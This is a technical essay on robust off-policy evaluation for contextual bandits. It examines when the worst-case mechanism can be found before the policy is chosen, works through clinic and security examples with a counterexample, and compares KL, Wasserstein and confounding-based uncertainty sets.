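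An assumption can again reduce the amount of data needed. If each test result and the final outcome depended only on the previous result and the previous treatment, the analyst would need to see just four combinations at each visit. About 27 patients would be enough to see all four at all ten visits with 95% probability. But checking the assumption would mean comparing patients with different earlier histories, which would require some of the data the assumption saved.

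### From treatments to the variables they change

The claim is about the values of the intervened variables, such as the drug's concentration in the blood. Positivity for treatments carries over to these variables as long as the mechanisms stay the same.

Let S be any variable that arises after treatment, and let B be a set of values it might take. Under a target policy π,

P_π(S in B) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) P(S in B | x, a)

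Under the logging policy, the same formula holds with π0 in place of π. Uniform overlap means that π0(a|x)/η is at least 1, so π(a|x) can never exceed it. Substituting the larger quantity gives

P_π(S in B) ≤ (1/η) P_π0(S in B)

If the logging policy could never produce a value in B, no policy using the same treatments can produce one either. This holds for an intervened variable, its descendants and the final outcome. It also holds for combinations, such as severe illness together with a high concentration, which matters when a descendant has several direct causes. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) uses the same set-up to compare the distribution of outcomes under two policies.

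For example, suppose concentrations at the clinic vary between patients on the same dose, and 1 patient in 1,000 goes above 1.2 under the logging policy. Since η is 0.05, at most 2% of patients would go above 1.2 under any new policy. Under the policy "none if mild, high if severe", the largest importance weight is 3.33, so at most 0.33% would.

The inequality also shows how an important event could be missing from the log. Suppose only mild patients on the high dose ever go above 1.2, and 1 in 30 of them does. Under the policy "high for everyone", 2% of all patients would go above 1.2. Under the logging policy only 0.1% do, so a log of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such case. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records. With ten decisions, the factor 1/η becomes 1/η¹⁰, which is 1,024 even when every propensity is one half, so an event that happened to 1 patient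 in 1,000 under the logging policy could happen to nearly everyone under the new one.

The derivation assumes that p(x) and P(S in B | x, a) are the same for both policies. Dawid and Constantinou call the corresponding condition for sequences "simple stability", and regard it as a very strong assumption that holds only in special cases, such as when treatment is randomised at each stage. The assumption would fail if the clinic switched to a version of the drug that patients absorb more easily, since the same three doses could then produce concentrations that were impossible before. The inequality doesn't cover such changes, but a worst-case analysis that treats the mechanism of the intervened variable as uncertain allows for them.

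### Continuous values

No log can contain every value of a continuous intervened variable, because a log of n records has at most n different values and the variable can take infinitely many. The synthetic data that Avery and colleagues use to test their method has this limit. The logging policy chooses among three treatments at random, and each treatment sets the intervened variable to a linear function of continuous context variables. The log therefore soon includes all three treatments but almost none of the variable's possible values.

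A more realistic aim is to see a value close to every possible value. Take the clinic whose doses are spread evenly between 0 and 20 mg, and divide that range into intervals of equal width. The earlier formula then gives the number of records needed for a 99% chance of at least one dose in every interval:

| Width of interval | Number of intervals | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 20 | about 153 |
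| 0.1 mg | 200 | about 1,981 |

A positive density at every dose isn't enough to determine these numbers. If doctors rarely prescribed doses near 20 mg, the last interval would have a much lower probability, so more data would be needed.

The grid only helps if nearby doses have similar effects. If the mean outcome changes by at most 0.02 per milligram, then with 1 mg intervals, the mean outcome at any unseen dose is within 0.02 of the mean outcome at some dose in the log. Continuity alone doesn't give such a bound, because a continuous curve can drop and recover between two neighbouring records. The 0.02 limit has to come from outside the data, for instance from pharmacology.

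Grids become impractical with several continuous variables. Dividing each of three variables into 20 intervals gives 8,000 cells, which would need about 109,000 records if the cells were equally common. With five variables, there are 3.2 million cells, which would need nearly 63 million records under the same assumption.

Avery and colleagues rely on structural equations instead. A straight line is a much stronger assumption than a limit on the rate of change, because a few well-separated values determine the whole line. They estimate the coefficient ranges from the full data, but use only 100 samples per variable in the worst-case calculation for the voting data and 1,000 for the synthetic data. They report that very few samples are enough to set most uncertain terms correctly. This is plausible if the equations have the right form, but it means that most of the values come from the model.

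One of their additional experiments tests a case where the assumed form is wrong. They took the sine of an outcome whose coefficients could be as large as 30, and scaled its direct causes to lie between 0 and 1. Changing one of those causes by just 0.001 could move the outcome by about 0.03, and the curve could rise and fall several times over the cause's range. The logging policy was still random, so every treatment had the same chance as before. The method's worst-case estimates became less accurate, though they still tended to be better than those of the two KL-based methods it was compared with. The policies it learned were much worse than on the linear data.

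## Why can the worst case be found before the policy is chosen?

Robust learning looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value. In principle, this requires a separate search for the worst case of each candidate policy, because the worst case can differ between policies. Avery and colleagues take a shortcut by finding the worst mechanisms once, using the logged data, and then looking for the best policy under those mechanisms. They justify this by arguing that every value of the intervened variable has already occurred, so a new policy can't make a worse mechanism possible. The shortcut is valid in many problems, but it needs a condition that positivity doesn't guarantee.

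### The uncertainty set

*Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, gives an example. Alice has to choose low, medium or high security for a new computer system, using data from older systems. The security level changes the number of login attempts allowed and the breadth of users' access rights, and both affect the number of breaches. The outcome heavily penalises breaches and gives some credit for convenience.

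Each uncertain variable W has an equation with an intercept, a coefficient for each direct cause z, and noise:

W = β₀ + Σ_z β_z z + ε

The uncertainty set contains every choice of parameters that satisfies

l_z ≤ β_z ≤ u_z, for each direct cause z

l₀ ≤ β₀ ≤ u₀

l_W ≤ W ≤ u_W

The noise can also change, from a fitted distribution ε⁰ to (ε⁰ + μ)σ, where μ shifts the distribution and σ scales it, each within its own range. Changing μ has the same effect as changing the intercept, so Avery and colleagues advise modelling only one of the two.

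Unlike the other limits, those on W itself restrict a combination of parameters instead of one parameter at a time. In the experiments, the only such limit is that no variable may be negative.

The method assigns ranges to only some variables. It tests whether each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, differs between datasets, such as those from different cities. If the test detects a difference, the method treats the variable as uncertain. Otherwise, it keeps the variable's mechanism fixed. This keeps the uncertainty set small, but the test can only detect differences among the datasets the analyst already has.

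### The argument for solving once

The proof makes three assumptions. The first is full positivity. The second is that mechanisms can change independently, so the worst mechanism for one variable can occur together with the worst for any other. (KL-based methods often allow a large change in either of two variables, but not in both.) The third is that no variable is negative, which the method enforces by rescaling the data to between 0 and 1 and adding the constraint above.

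The proof then considers three groups of variables.

The treatment doesn't affect some variables, such as the new system's authentication requirements in Alice's problem. The treatment doesn't appear in the equations for these variables, so changing the policy doesn't change them.

The **intervened variables** are the login attempts and the access rights. They have a separate equation for each treatment, with separate parameters. A new policy may choose high security more often, but the worst parameters for high security are still specific to that treatment.

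The descendants of the intervened variables are the breaches and the outcome. A new policy changes how often each value of the intervened variables occurs, and those values enter the descendants' equations. The worst parameters must satisfy the constraints at every value in the log, and the proof uses positivity to ensure that, with enough data, the log contains every value. Avery and colleagues conclude that a new policy can't lead to worse parameters, because the constraints already cover every value.

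The argument holds for the severe patients at the clinic, whose mean outcome is 0.2 + βL with β between 0.2 and 0.5. Since the concentration L is never negative, β = 0.2 gives the lowest mean outcome at every concentration, and therefore at every dose.

### What the shortcut saves

A solver first minimises the average outcome over the uncertainty set, using the treatments in the log. The outcome equation, with the parameters that give this minimum, is then used as the reward function for learning the policy. When there is only one decision to make, the learned policy chooses the treatment with the highest predicted outcome in each context.

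The second step needs only some of the equations. If the analyst writes the outcome as a sum of terms, any term without the treatment adds the same amount whichever treatment a person receives. Avery and colleagues show that only the intervened variables' equations, and the coefficients that carry those variables' effects to the outcome, can change the best treatment. For example, the policy should keep an intervened variable low if its coefficient β is negative and high if β is positive.

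The KL-based methods in the paper's comparison instead alternate between updating the worst distribution and updating the policy. They could update the policy up to 500 times, with 50 passes through the data each time. Learning took up to two hours with the standard KL method, while all the shortcut's runs finished within an hour. A "factored" KL method, which sets separate limits on changes in contexts and in outcomes, took up to 23 hours for evaluation alone.

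### When is one mechanism worst for every policy?

Let s be the combination of values that determines the mean outcome, such as a patient's severity and drug concentration. Let m(s) be the mean outcome at s under mechanism m, and let q_π(s) be the share of cases that have the values s under policy π. The policy's value is then

V(π, m) = Σₛ q_π(s) m(s)

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) derives a similar formula for sequences of decisions. The formula multiplies the expected reward in each situation by how often the policy reaches that situation, then adds the results to get the policy's value.

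**Lemma.** Suppose the uncertainty set U contains a mechanism m\* such that m\*(s) ≤ m(s) for every seen value s and every m in U. Then m\* is the worst mechanism for every policy that produces only seen values.

**Proof.** For any such policy π and any m in U,

V(π, m) − V(π, m\*) = Σₛ q_π(s) [m(s) − m\*(s)] ≥ 0

because the shares can't be negative and neither can the differences in brackets. It follows that

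max over π of ( min over m in U of V(π, m) ) = max over π of V(π, m\*)

so finding m\* first and the policy second gives the right answer. The proof takes the shares q_π(s) to be the same for every mechanism in U, so U may contain different ways for the outcome to depend on s, but not different ways for s to arise.

The condition is also necessary if, for each seen value, some available policy assigns that value to every case. If another mechanism had a lower mean outcome than m\* at one of these values, m\* would not be the worst case for the policy that assigns that value to every case.

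*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) states a more general result, the "interchangeability principle". Under this principle, a function minimises an expected value exactly when it minimises the quantity being averaged at almost every point. The principle requires a set of functions that the analyst can splice, using one on some values and another on the rest. Straight lines don't have this property, because changing the slope to lower the outcome at one value also changes the outcome at others.

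### When ranges for coefficients are enough

Interval constraints often provide the mechanism the lemma needs. If z ≥ 0, then β_z z is never below l_z z. Setting the intercept, the mean noise and every coefficient to their lowest allowed values therefore gives the lowest mean of W at every combination of its direct causes. *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* (2024) uses the same property in linear programming, where raising every coefficient on non-negative variables tightens an upper limit on their weighted sum and lowering them loosens it.

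With several equations, the analyst has to work backwards from the outcome. More breaches make Alice's outcome worse, so the worst mechanism for breaches is the one that produces the most of them, with its coefficients at their upper limits. Whether higher or lower values of login attempts and access rights are worse then depends on whether they increase or reduce breaches.

Without the requirement that z be non-negative, the worst value of β could depend on z. Suppose W = 0.5 + βz, where z runs from −1 to 1 and β from 0.1 to 0.3. The lowest outcome at z = 1 is 0.6, with β = 0.1, but the lowest at z = −1 is 0.2, with β = 0.3.

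Rescaling z to run from 0 to 1 can make the shortcut work, but only by adding a mechanism to the uncertainty set U that the original range of β excluded. With z′ = (z + 1)/2, the equation becomes W = (0.5 − β) + 2βz′, so the intercept ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 and the slope from 0.2 to 0.6. If the analyst treats these as separate ranges, U includes a line with an intercept of 0.2 and a slope of 0.2. The shortcut works because this line is the lowest everywhere, but its value at z = 1 is 0.4, where none of the original mechanisms went below 0.6.

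The limits on W itself create another difficulty, because the mechanism with every coefficient at its lowest value belongs to U only if it keeps W within those limits at every seen value.

### A counterexample with two direct causes

Suppose a security setting can limit login attempts (s₁ = 1), restrict access rights (s₂ = 1), do both or do neither. The variable W is an invented score for how well the system works:

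W = 0.2 + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂

Both coefficients lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and W can't be negative. In the log, s₁ = 1 in 30% of records and s₂ = 1 in 50%. All four combinations of s₁ and s₂ appear, so positivity holds.

If both coefficients were −0.2, a system with both restrictions would score −0.2, so U excludes this mechanism. For that combination, U requires b₁ + b₂ ≥ −0.2, so one coefficient can reach its lower limit only if the other is at least zero.

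The expected score in the log is 0.2 + 0.3b₁ + 0.5b₂. Access restrictions are more common than login limits, so the worst choice is b₁ = 0 and b₂ = −0.2, which gives 0.10. A policy that always limits login attempts and still restricts access half the time has an expected score of 0.2 + b₁ + 0.5b₂. The worst choice for this policy is b₁ = −0.2 and b₂ = 0, which gives 0, but the mechanism found from the log would still predict 0.10.

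| Login limits | Access restrictions | Share of log | Score if (b₁, b₂) = (0, −0.2) | Score if (b₁, b₂) = (−0.2, 0) | Lowest score in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| yes | no | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.35 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No mechanism in U has the lowest score in every row, so the lemma doesn't apply. Positivity holds in this example because the log contains every combination, so changing the policy doesn't add or remove constraints, and the set of allowed mechanisms stays the same. The proof fails at the step from a fixed set to a fixed worst mechanism. The worst mechanism minimises an average whose weights depend on the policy, so it can change when the policy does.

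Assuming that different variables' mechanisms change independently doesn't help, because b₁ and b₂ belong to the same variable. The proof requires the ban on negative values so that lower coefficients always mean lower outcomes, but that ban stops both coefficients from reaching their lower limits.

The shortcut can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the outcome is W plus a guaranteed 0.05 for limiting login attempts, perhaps because an insurer offers a discount. The mechanism found from the log is still (0, −0.2), and under it the best setting is to limit login attempts without restricting access, with a predicted value of 0.25. But that setting's real worst-case value is 0.05, while doing neither guarantees 0.20.

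The same problem can affect intervened variables. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are characteristics of the people who receive a treatment, and W is the variable it changes. A policy that gives the treatment only to people with s₁ = 1 changes the weights as before. The worst parameters are specific to the treatment, as in the proof, but they also depend on who receives it.

Even variables that the treatment doesn't affect can have a different worst case for each policy. Suppose the clinic's share of mild patients could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, with the mean outcomes unchanged. For the policy "no dose for anyone", the worst mix has 30% mild patients, because untreated severe patients do badly. The worst mix for "high for everyone" has 60%, because mild patients do worse than severe ones on the high dose. An analyst who used the 30% mix for both policies would calculate the worst-case value of "high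 for everyone" as 0.64 instead of 0.58.

This affects evaluation more than learning. The policy "none if mild, high if severe" is best within each group, so it is best for any mix of the two groups. Avery and colleagues similarly argue that a change in how often contexts occur doesn't change the best treatment in each one. That reasoning assumes that the policy can treat each context separately. If the clinic had only enough of the drug for some patients, or needed one dose for everyone, the mix could affect the choice.

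Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, found a similar dependence when the limit applies to errors in all the rewards together. The worst case lowers a reward more when the policy produces that context–treatment pair more often. For a single decision with two possible pairs and a Euclidean radius of 0.1, their formula lowers both rewards by about 0.071 if the policy produces each pair half the time. If the policy produces one pair 90% of the time, the formula lowers that pair's reward by about 0.099 and the other's by about 0.011.

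### Changes that create new treatment values

The claim that every value has already occurred also assumes that the intervened variable's mechanism stays the same, but the uncertainty set can include changes in what a treatment does.

Suppose a new version of the clinic's drug produces between 80% and 120% of the earlier concentration at each dose. The high dose, which always gave a concentration of 1, could now give 0.8 or 1.2, and neither value is in the log.

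This can make two variables' worst mechanisms incompatible. Suppose the drug might now harm severe patients, so that β can be as low as −0.2. At a concentration of 1, the mean score is then 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, just within the limit. At 1.2 it is −0.04, which isn't a possible score. The most harmful β and the strongest absorption are each acceptable alone but can't occur together, which violates the assumption that they can change independently. A solver that checks the limit only at the logged concentrations will miss this conflict.

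The log also has no direct evidence about outcomes at the new concentrations, so the true outcome at 1.2 could be far below any line in U. The policy would never have chosen a new dose, so checking the propensities would reveal no problem.

The synthetic data in Avery and colleagues' experiment includes changes of this kind, because the slopes in the intervened variable's equations vary by up to 0.2 in either direction. Extrapolation does little harm in the main version of the experiment, because the equations that generate the later variables really are linear.

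### How to repair the argument

An analyst can first check whether the lemma applies by setting each coefficient to its worst limit and predicting every uncertain variable, both at the logged values and at any new values that the policies or shifted mechanisms could produce. If every prediction stays within its variable's limits, one mechanism is worst for every policy, at least when the distribution of contexts is fixed.

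This check can easily fail with rescaled data. If rescaling makes a variable's smallest recorded value exactly 0, any mechanism that lowers that record's value breaks the non-negativity limit. Avery and colleagues suggest a related procedure to save time on large problems: solving with perhaps ten samples, checking the full training data for negative values, adding a few of the samples that have them, and solving again. This enforces the limit, but it doesn't make the solution the worst case for every policy.

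Another option is to use an equation whose output can't leave the permitted range. For a binary variable, the method already passes the linear equation through a logistic curve, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Lower coefficients then always mean a lower probability, and the analyst doesn't need a separate limit on W. The solver approximates the curve with three straight segments, which is fairly rough in places. At −2, for example, it gives 0.20 instead of about 0.12. But the segments never slope downwards, so the lowest coefficients still give the lowest probability at every value.

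If no mechanism is worst everywhere, the analyst can find the lowest outcome in U separately for each seen value, as in the last column of the table. Averaging these outcomes according to a policy's shares gives a valid lower bound for any policy, and the analyst needs to compute them only once. In the insurance example, this correctly leads to using neither restriction. However, the estimate is more pessimistic for policies that produce several different values. The bound for the logged policy is 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, although no single mechanism in U gives that policy an average outcome below 0.10.

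Researchers who study sequential decisions call an uncertainty set "rectangular" when the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, or for each pair of state and action. Grand-Clément shows how this structure makes it possible to compute robust policies efficiently. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that for general uncertainty sets, even approximating a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. It also says that choosing the worst case separately for every state-action pair can produce overly conservative policies. Gadot and colleagues prove that, when the rewards are linked, the usual state-by-state method in effect solves the problem for the smallest state-by-state set that contains the real one, and this set can be much larger than the real one.

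The method's own computation may make a similar change. When a direct cause z is uncertain, the solver has to handle the product of two unknowns, β_z and z. Avery and colleagues replace the product with a new variable, v, restricted to l_z z ≤ v ≤ u_z z. They take this technique from a modelling guide by AIMMS, a maker of optimisation software, in which the coefficient is recovered afterwards as v/z. Each record has its own v and z, so the coefficient can differ from record to record unless a further constraint makes all the ratios equal, and the published constraints don't include one. The reformulation is therefore exact for a single record but looser than the original equation for many. This could give a lowest outcome for each record separately, which helps the shortcut but makes the bound more conservative.

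An analyst who wants the exact answer can instead search for the policy and the mechanism together. One way is to start with a list of mechanisms and find the policy with the best worst case over that list, then add the worst mechanism in U for that policy to the list and repeat. In the insurance example, the list starts with (0, −0.2), and the best policy against it is to limit login attempts. The worst mechanism for that policy is (−0.2, 0), which joins the list. The best policy against both mechanisms is to use neither restriction. Its value is at least 0.20 under every mechanism in U, so the search stops after two rounds.

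This is different from exchanging the maximum and the minimum. Gadot and colleagues prove that for any convex set of possible rewards,

max over π of min over R = min over R of max over π

where R is the reward function and both sides refer to the policy's value. The right-hand side finds the reward function that leaves the best policy with the lowest value. The shortcut finds the mechanism that is worst for the logged treatments. In the insurance example, exchanging the order correctly gives 0.20, while the shortcut gives 0.25.

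None of these repairs provides evidence about concentrations that never occurred. The analyst has to either limit the shifts so that the intervened variable takes only observed values, or justify an assumption about the outcome between and beyond those values.

### What the experiments found

The experiments compare the method with the factored KL method and with the standard method from *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Each result comes from ten trials. The evaluation measure is bias, the estimated worst-case value minus the actual one, so a negative bias means the estimate was too pessimistic.

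For the synthetic data, Avery and colleagues generated 1,000 possible datasets and took the lowest return as the true worst case. They report that their method had the least bias in every comparison, across different amounts of uncertainty, numbers of uncertain variables and sample sizes. The comparison favours their method because the data came from linear equations of the same form as those it fits. Also, with many uncertain coefficients, the lowest return from 1,000 random datasets may be well above the true minimum.

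The method was fairly robust to some mistakes in the model. Assuming uniform noise when the real noise was normal made little difference. Connecting variables to the wrong causes, or leaving uncertain variables out of the uncertainty set, made the bias vary more between trials.

The learning results depended partly on whether the KL methods converged. The factored method didn't converge on the synthetic data, which the authors attribute to the very large KL radius it needed for the contexts. After they added a small amount of noise to the variables, neither KL method converged, even with unlimited restarts. Neither converged on the two nonlinear datasets. The standard KL method did converge on the original synthetic data, but its policies varied more from trial to trial than the new method's.

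This is good evidence that the shortcut is practical, but it doesn't test the proof, because the rival methods use different uncertainty sets. A direct test would compare the shortcut with a joint search over the same set of structural equations.

With the Michigan voting data, the researchers trained on five cities and took the city with the lowest return as the true worst case. Their method again gave the least biased evaluations. For learning policies, however, it did no better than either KL method and did slightly worse at some sample sizes. The researchers conclude that learning a good worst-case policy didn't require the causal factorisation here, and that model errors reduced their method's performance somewhat. The voting data also can't be used to test the part of the proof that relies on positivity, because the letters act directly on the outcome, which has no descendants.

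## Which worst-case methods stay within the observed values?

Avery and colleagues describe uncertainty through ranges for the coefficients of causal equations. Most other robust bandit methods use the set of all distributions within some distance of P0, the distribution behind the data. Such a set may include distributions that give weight to values P0 never produces. It may also contain a single distribution that is worst for every policy, which is what makes it valid to find the worst case before choosing the policy. A set can have either property without the other.

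### KL divergence and unseen values

The KL divergence of a possible future distribution P from P0 is

D(P‖P0) = Σ_z P(z) ln[P(z) / P0(z)]

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. Each z describes a case in full: its context and the outcomes it would have under every treatment. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. If P gives some z a positive probability and P0 gives it none, the ratio is infinite and so is the divergence. No set with a finite radius can therefore include P.

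This sharply distinguishes rare events from impossible ones. With a radius of 0.1, a drug reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 under P0 could affect up to 3.7% of patients in the future. A reaction that affects one in a million could affect up to 1.2%. A reaction with zero probability under P0 stays at zero for any radius. In practice the analyst has a log instead of P0, and a log of 10,000 records has a 99% chance of missing the one-in-a-million reaction. If the reaction is missing, an estimate that only reweights those records also leaves it out.

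KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(P‖P0) = Σ_z P0(z) f(P(z) / P0(z))

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. For KL, f(t) = t ln t. Probability that P places outside the support of P0 adds to the divergence in proportion to the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. That limit is infinite for KL and for the chi-squared divergence, where f(t) = (t − 1)², so both exclude unseen values. For total variation, f(t) = |t − 1|/2 and the limit is only 1/2. Moving 10% of cases to a completely new value gives a total variation distance of 0.1, so a set with that radius includes the change unless the analyst rules it out separately.

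### A different worst case for each policy

Blanchet and colleagues show that the worst-case value over a KL set with radius δ is

inf over P of E_P[Y(π)] = sup over α ≥ 0 of ( −α ln E_P0[exp(−Y(π)/α)] − αδ )

This replaces a search over all distributions in the set with a search over one number, α. The expectation on the right is estimated by importance weighting, which is the step that requires positivity.

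They also describe the worst distribution itself. When the best α, written α\*, is above zero, it is

P(z) = P0(z) · exp(−Y(π)/α\*) / E_P0[exp(−Y(π)/α\*)]

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It shifts probability from cases with high outcomes to cases with low outcomes. The formula contains Y(π), the outcome under policy π, so the worst distribution generally differs from one policy to another.

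For example, suppose two treatments, A and B, each succeed (outcome 1) or fail (outcome 0) with probability one half, independently of each other. With a KL radius of 0.1, the worst distribution for the policy "always A" lowers A's success rate to about 0.28, with α\* of about 1.06. By symmetry, "always B" has the same worst-case value.

| Outcome under A | Outcome under B | Probability under P0 | Worst for "always A" | Worst for "always B" |
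|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Under the distribution that is worst for "always A", B still succeeds half the time. No distribution in the set is worst for both policies, because lowering both success rates to 0.28 would require a divergence of 0.2. Every combination in the table was possible under P0, so this is another case where having seen every value doesn't justify solving for the worst case only once for both policies.

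The mistake can change the decision. If a success with B is worth only 0.9, "always A" is the better constant policy, with a worst-case value of 0.28 against 0.25 for "always B". An analyst who kept the distribution that is worst for A would predict 0.45 for B and choose B. In the original example, tossing a coin for each patient would do better than either constant policy, because the worst distribution would have to lower both success rates within the same radius and could bring them down only to about 0.34.

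### When the outcome is success or failure

In *Factored DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), Mu, Chandak and colleagues point out a weakness of these joint KL sets. When outcomes are binary, as with clicks or votes, robust learning can return the same policy as ordinary learning.

The reason is easiest to see for policies that don't randomise, because their worst-case value depends only on their success rate under P0 and always rises with it. With a radius of 0.1, success rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 give worst-case values of about 0.28, 0.49 and 0.60. The policy with the highest ordinary value therefore also has the highest worst-case value. The analyst chooses the same policy as before and gains only a more cautious estimate of how well it will do.

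### Separate limits for contexts and outcomes

Mu and colleagues therefore put one KL limit on the mix of contexts and another on the outcomes of each context–treatment pair. They first find the lowest mean outcome for each pair:

Q(x, a) = inf over P(Y | x, a) of E[Y | x, a]

They then find the worst mix of contexts for the policy:

V(π) = inf over p of Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) Q(x, a)

The outcome part of this set is rectangular, since each pair has its own limit. In the example with treatments A and B, a separate radius of 0.1 for each treatment allows both success rates to be 0.28 at once. The same distribution is then worst for every policy, so Mu and colleagues compute the Q values once and reuse them. However, the coin-toss policy's worst-case value falls from 0.34 to 0.28, because both success rates can now fall together.

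The worst mix of contexts still depends on the policy, as it did for "no dose for anyone" and "high for everyone" at the clinic, so it has to be found separately for each policy.

The factored method did better than the joint KL method when the contexts shifted in a simulation, an image-labelling task and the Michigan voting data. When the contexts barely changed, it did slightly worse than ordinary learning. The comparison somewhat favours the factored method, because the researchers expected mainly context shifts and set its outcome radius to just 0.001. For the voting data, they also chose cities whose voters differed greatly from those in the training city.

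Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, keep the mix of contexts fixed and let only the outcomes change. They argue that an analyst can often observe the contexts in the new setting and correct for the new mix directly. Changes in how people respond are harder to correct for, because the analyst can't measure them before using the policy.

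Wang and colleagues' set limits the joint distribution of all the potential outcomes within each context. The problem with treatments A and B then recurs in every context, because the worst distribution for A leaves B's outcomes unchanged. But a policy that doesn't randomise uses only one treatment in each context, so they can calculate the worst value of each treatment in each context and combine the values for the treatments a policy uses. This takes one calculation per treatment instead of one per policy, even though no single distribution in the set is worst for all policies. The same combination would be too pessimistic for a policy that randomises. Wang and colleagues leave the extension to continuous treatments for future work.

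In their simulation with 19,500 records and a radius of 0.1, the learned policies averaged a worst-case value of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for an adapted version of the joint KL method. A second test randomly sampled changed outcome distributions exactly 0.1 away and recorded the lowest average outcome, which was 0.217 for the learned policies and 0.202 for the adapted method. The advantage is large on the criterion their method was built to optimise, but much smaller for random changes of the same size.

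### One worst population under hidden confounding

In some models of hidden confounding, the same case is worst for every policy. These models instead assume that the future population is the same as the logged one, but allow that an unrecorded factor may have influenced who got which treatment.

Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, study a model with two options, treatment and no treatment. They assume that learning the hidden factor would change a patient's odds of treatment, given the recorded context, by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. Any outcome under treatment is then between 1/Γ and Γ times as likely among untreated patients as among treated patients with the same context. If treated patients never have an outcome, its probability under treatment is also zero for untreated patients, so the set contains no unseen values.

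Jin and colleagues also derive the worst distribution. When lower outcomes are worse, it multiplies the probabilities of the lowest outcomes by Γ and the rest by 1/Γ, with the cut-off set so that the probabilities sum to one. For every outcome level, this same distribution makes falling below that level as likely as possible, so it also gives the lowest mean.

Suppose all patients have the same recorded context, half received treatment, and Γ = 2. Treated patients had outcomes of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, each equally often. Untreated patients had 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, also equally often. In the worst case, the untreated patients would have averaged 0.45 with treatment, and the treated patients would have averaged 0.35 without it. One population with two hidden types of patient produces both results:

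| Hidden type | Share of patients | Share of the type treated | Mean if treated | Mean if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

This population reproduces the log exactly. Treating everyone gives 0.525 and treating no one gives 0.425, each the lowest value the model allows for that policy. Any policy based on the recorded context gives a weighted average of the two, so the same population is the worst case for all such policies. With several contexts, the construction works within each one as long as the proportions of the contexts are fixed.

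In this worst case, the doctors knew something useful about the patients' types and mostly gave each type the treatment that suited it. Their decisions averaged 0.55, more than any policy could average without using the type.

### Wasserstein sets and new values

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) argues that future distributions often contain new values. In one of its examples, two groups of patients have age distributions that differ only at 55 and 60. The KL divergence between them is infinite because the groups don't have the same set of ages, although the difference may matter little medically.

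The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Shen and colleagues use the smallest average squared distance over all ways of moving it. If a tenth of patients were 60 instead of 55, the distance would be 0.1 × 5² = 2.5, so a set with that radius would include the new ages.

KL divergence does not depend on how far apart values are. Shen and colleagues give an example with two altered distributions of patients' risk scores, both with a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original. High-risk patients are less common in one of them than in the original, and its Wasserstein distance from the original is 2.07. The other resembles the original more closely and has a Wasserstein distance of 1.42.

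The Wasserstein distance also makes the radius easier to choose in practice. An analyst can split the log in half and measure the distance between the halves. With many possible contexts, each half will probably contain some that the other lacks, so the KL divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is still usable.

However, the method needs to know what happens at the new values. For a function g that gives the mean outcome at each value z, the worst case with radius ε is

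sup over λ ≥ 0 of ( E_P0[ inf over z′ of ( g(z′) + λ(z − z′)² ) ] − λε )

The inner minimum covers every possible z′, including values with no records. Shen and colleagues, who work with costs instead of benefits, assume the cost is a known function of some recorded result, such as blood pressure after treatment or whether a user clicked. If only the cost is recorded, they suggest using it directly, or giving every unobserved result the maximum cost.

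Assuming the function is known is reasonable when the analyst designs the score, for example by counting each click as one point. It is a much stronger assumption when the function describes an unknown causal mechanism. Severe patients on the clinic's high dose all have a drug concentration of 1 and a mean health score of 0.7. A radius of 0.04 allows all of them to move to a concentration of 0.8, so the worst-case mean is 0.6 if the line 0.2 + 0.5L is correct. If the analyst instead assigns a score of 0 to every unseen concentration, any positive radius gives a worst case of 0, because it allows everyone to move to a concentration just below 1. Recording concentrations in steps of 0.1 helps only at very small radii. A radius of 0.001 would then give 0.63, but a radius of 0.01 would again give 0.

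The theoretical guarantees are also narrower than the age example might suggest, because they assume a known, finite list of contexts that all have positive probability in the original population, and a positive lower bound on every propensity. A context may be missing from a small sample by chance, but the guarantees don't cover contexts that can't occur in the original population.

Shen and colleagues let each context–treatment pair's costs vary independently and put a separate limit on the mix of contexts. As in the factored KL method, the worst costs are the same for every policy, but the worst mix of contexts can differ between policies. The radius has a large effect on the result. On data from a stroke trial with 19,435 patients, the worst-case cost of a random policy under one version of the method was 0.53 at a radius of 0.03 and 0.79 at a radius of 0.1.

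### Several decisions in a row

Even a rectangular set can have different worst cases for different policies when treatment involves several decisions. Suppose every patient takes a drug at the first visit, and between 20% and 50% of them develop a side effect. At the second visit, the doctor decides whether to continue the drug. Patients with the side effect do fairly well if they stop, perhaps because the drug has already worked.

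| Second decision | Mean outcome with side effect | Mean outcome without |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Stop | 0.6 | 0.5 |

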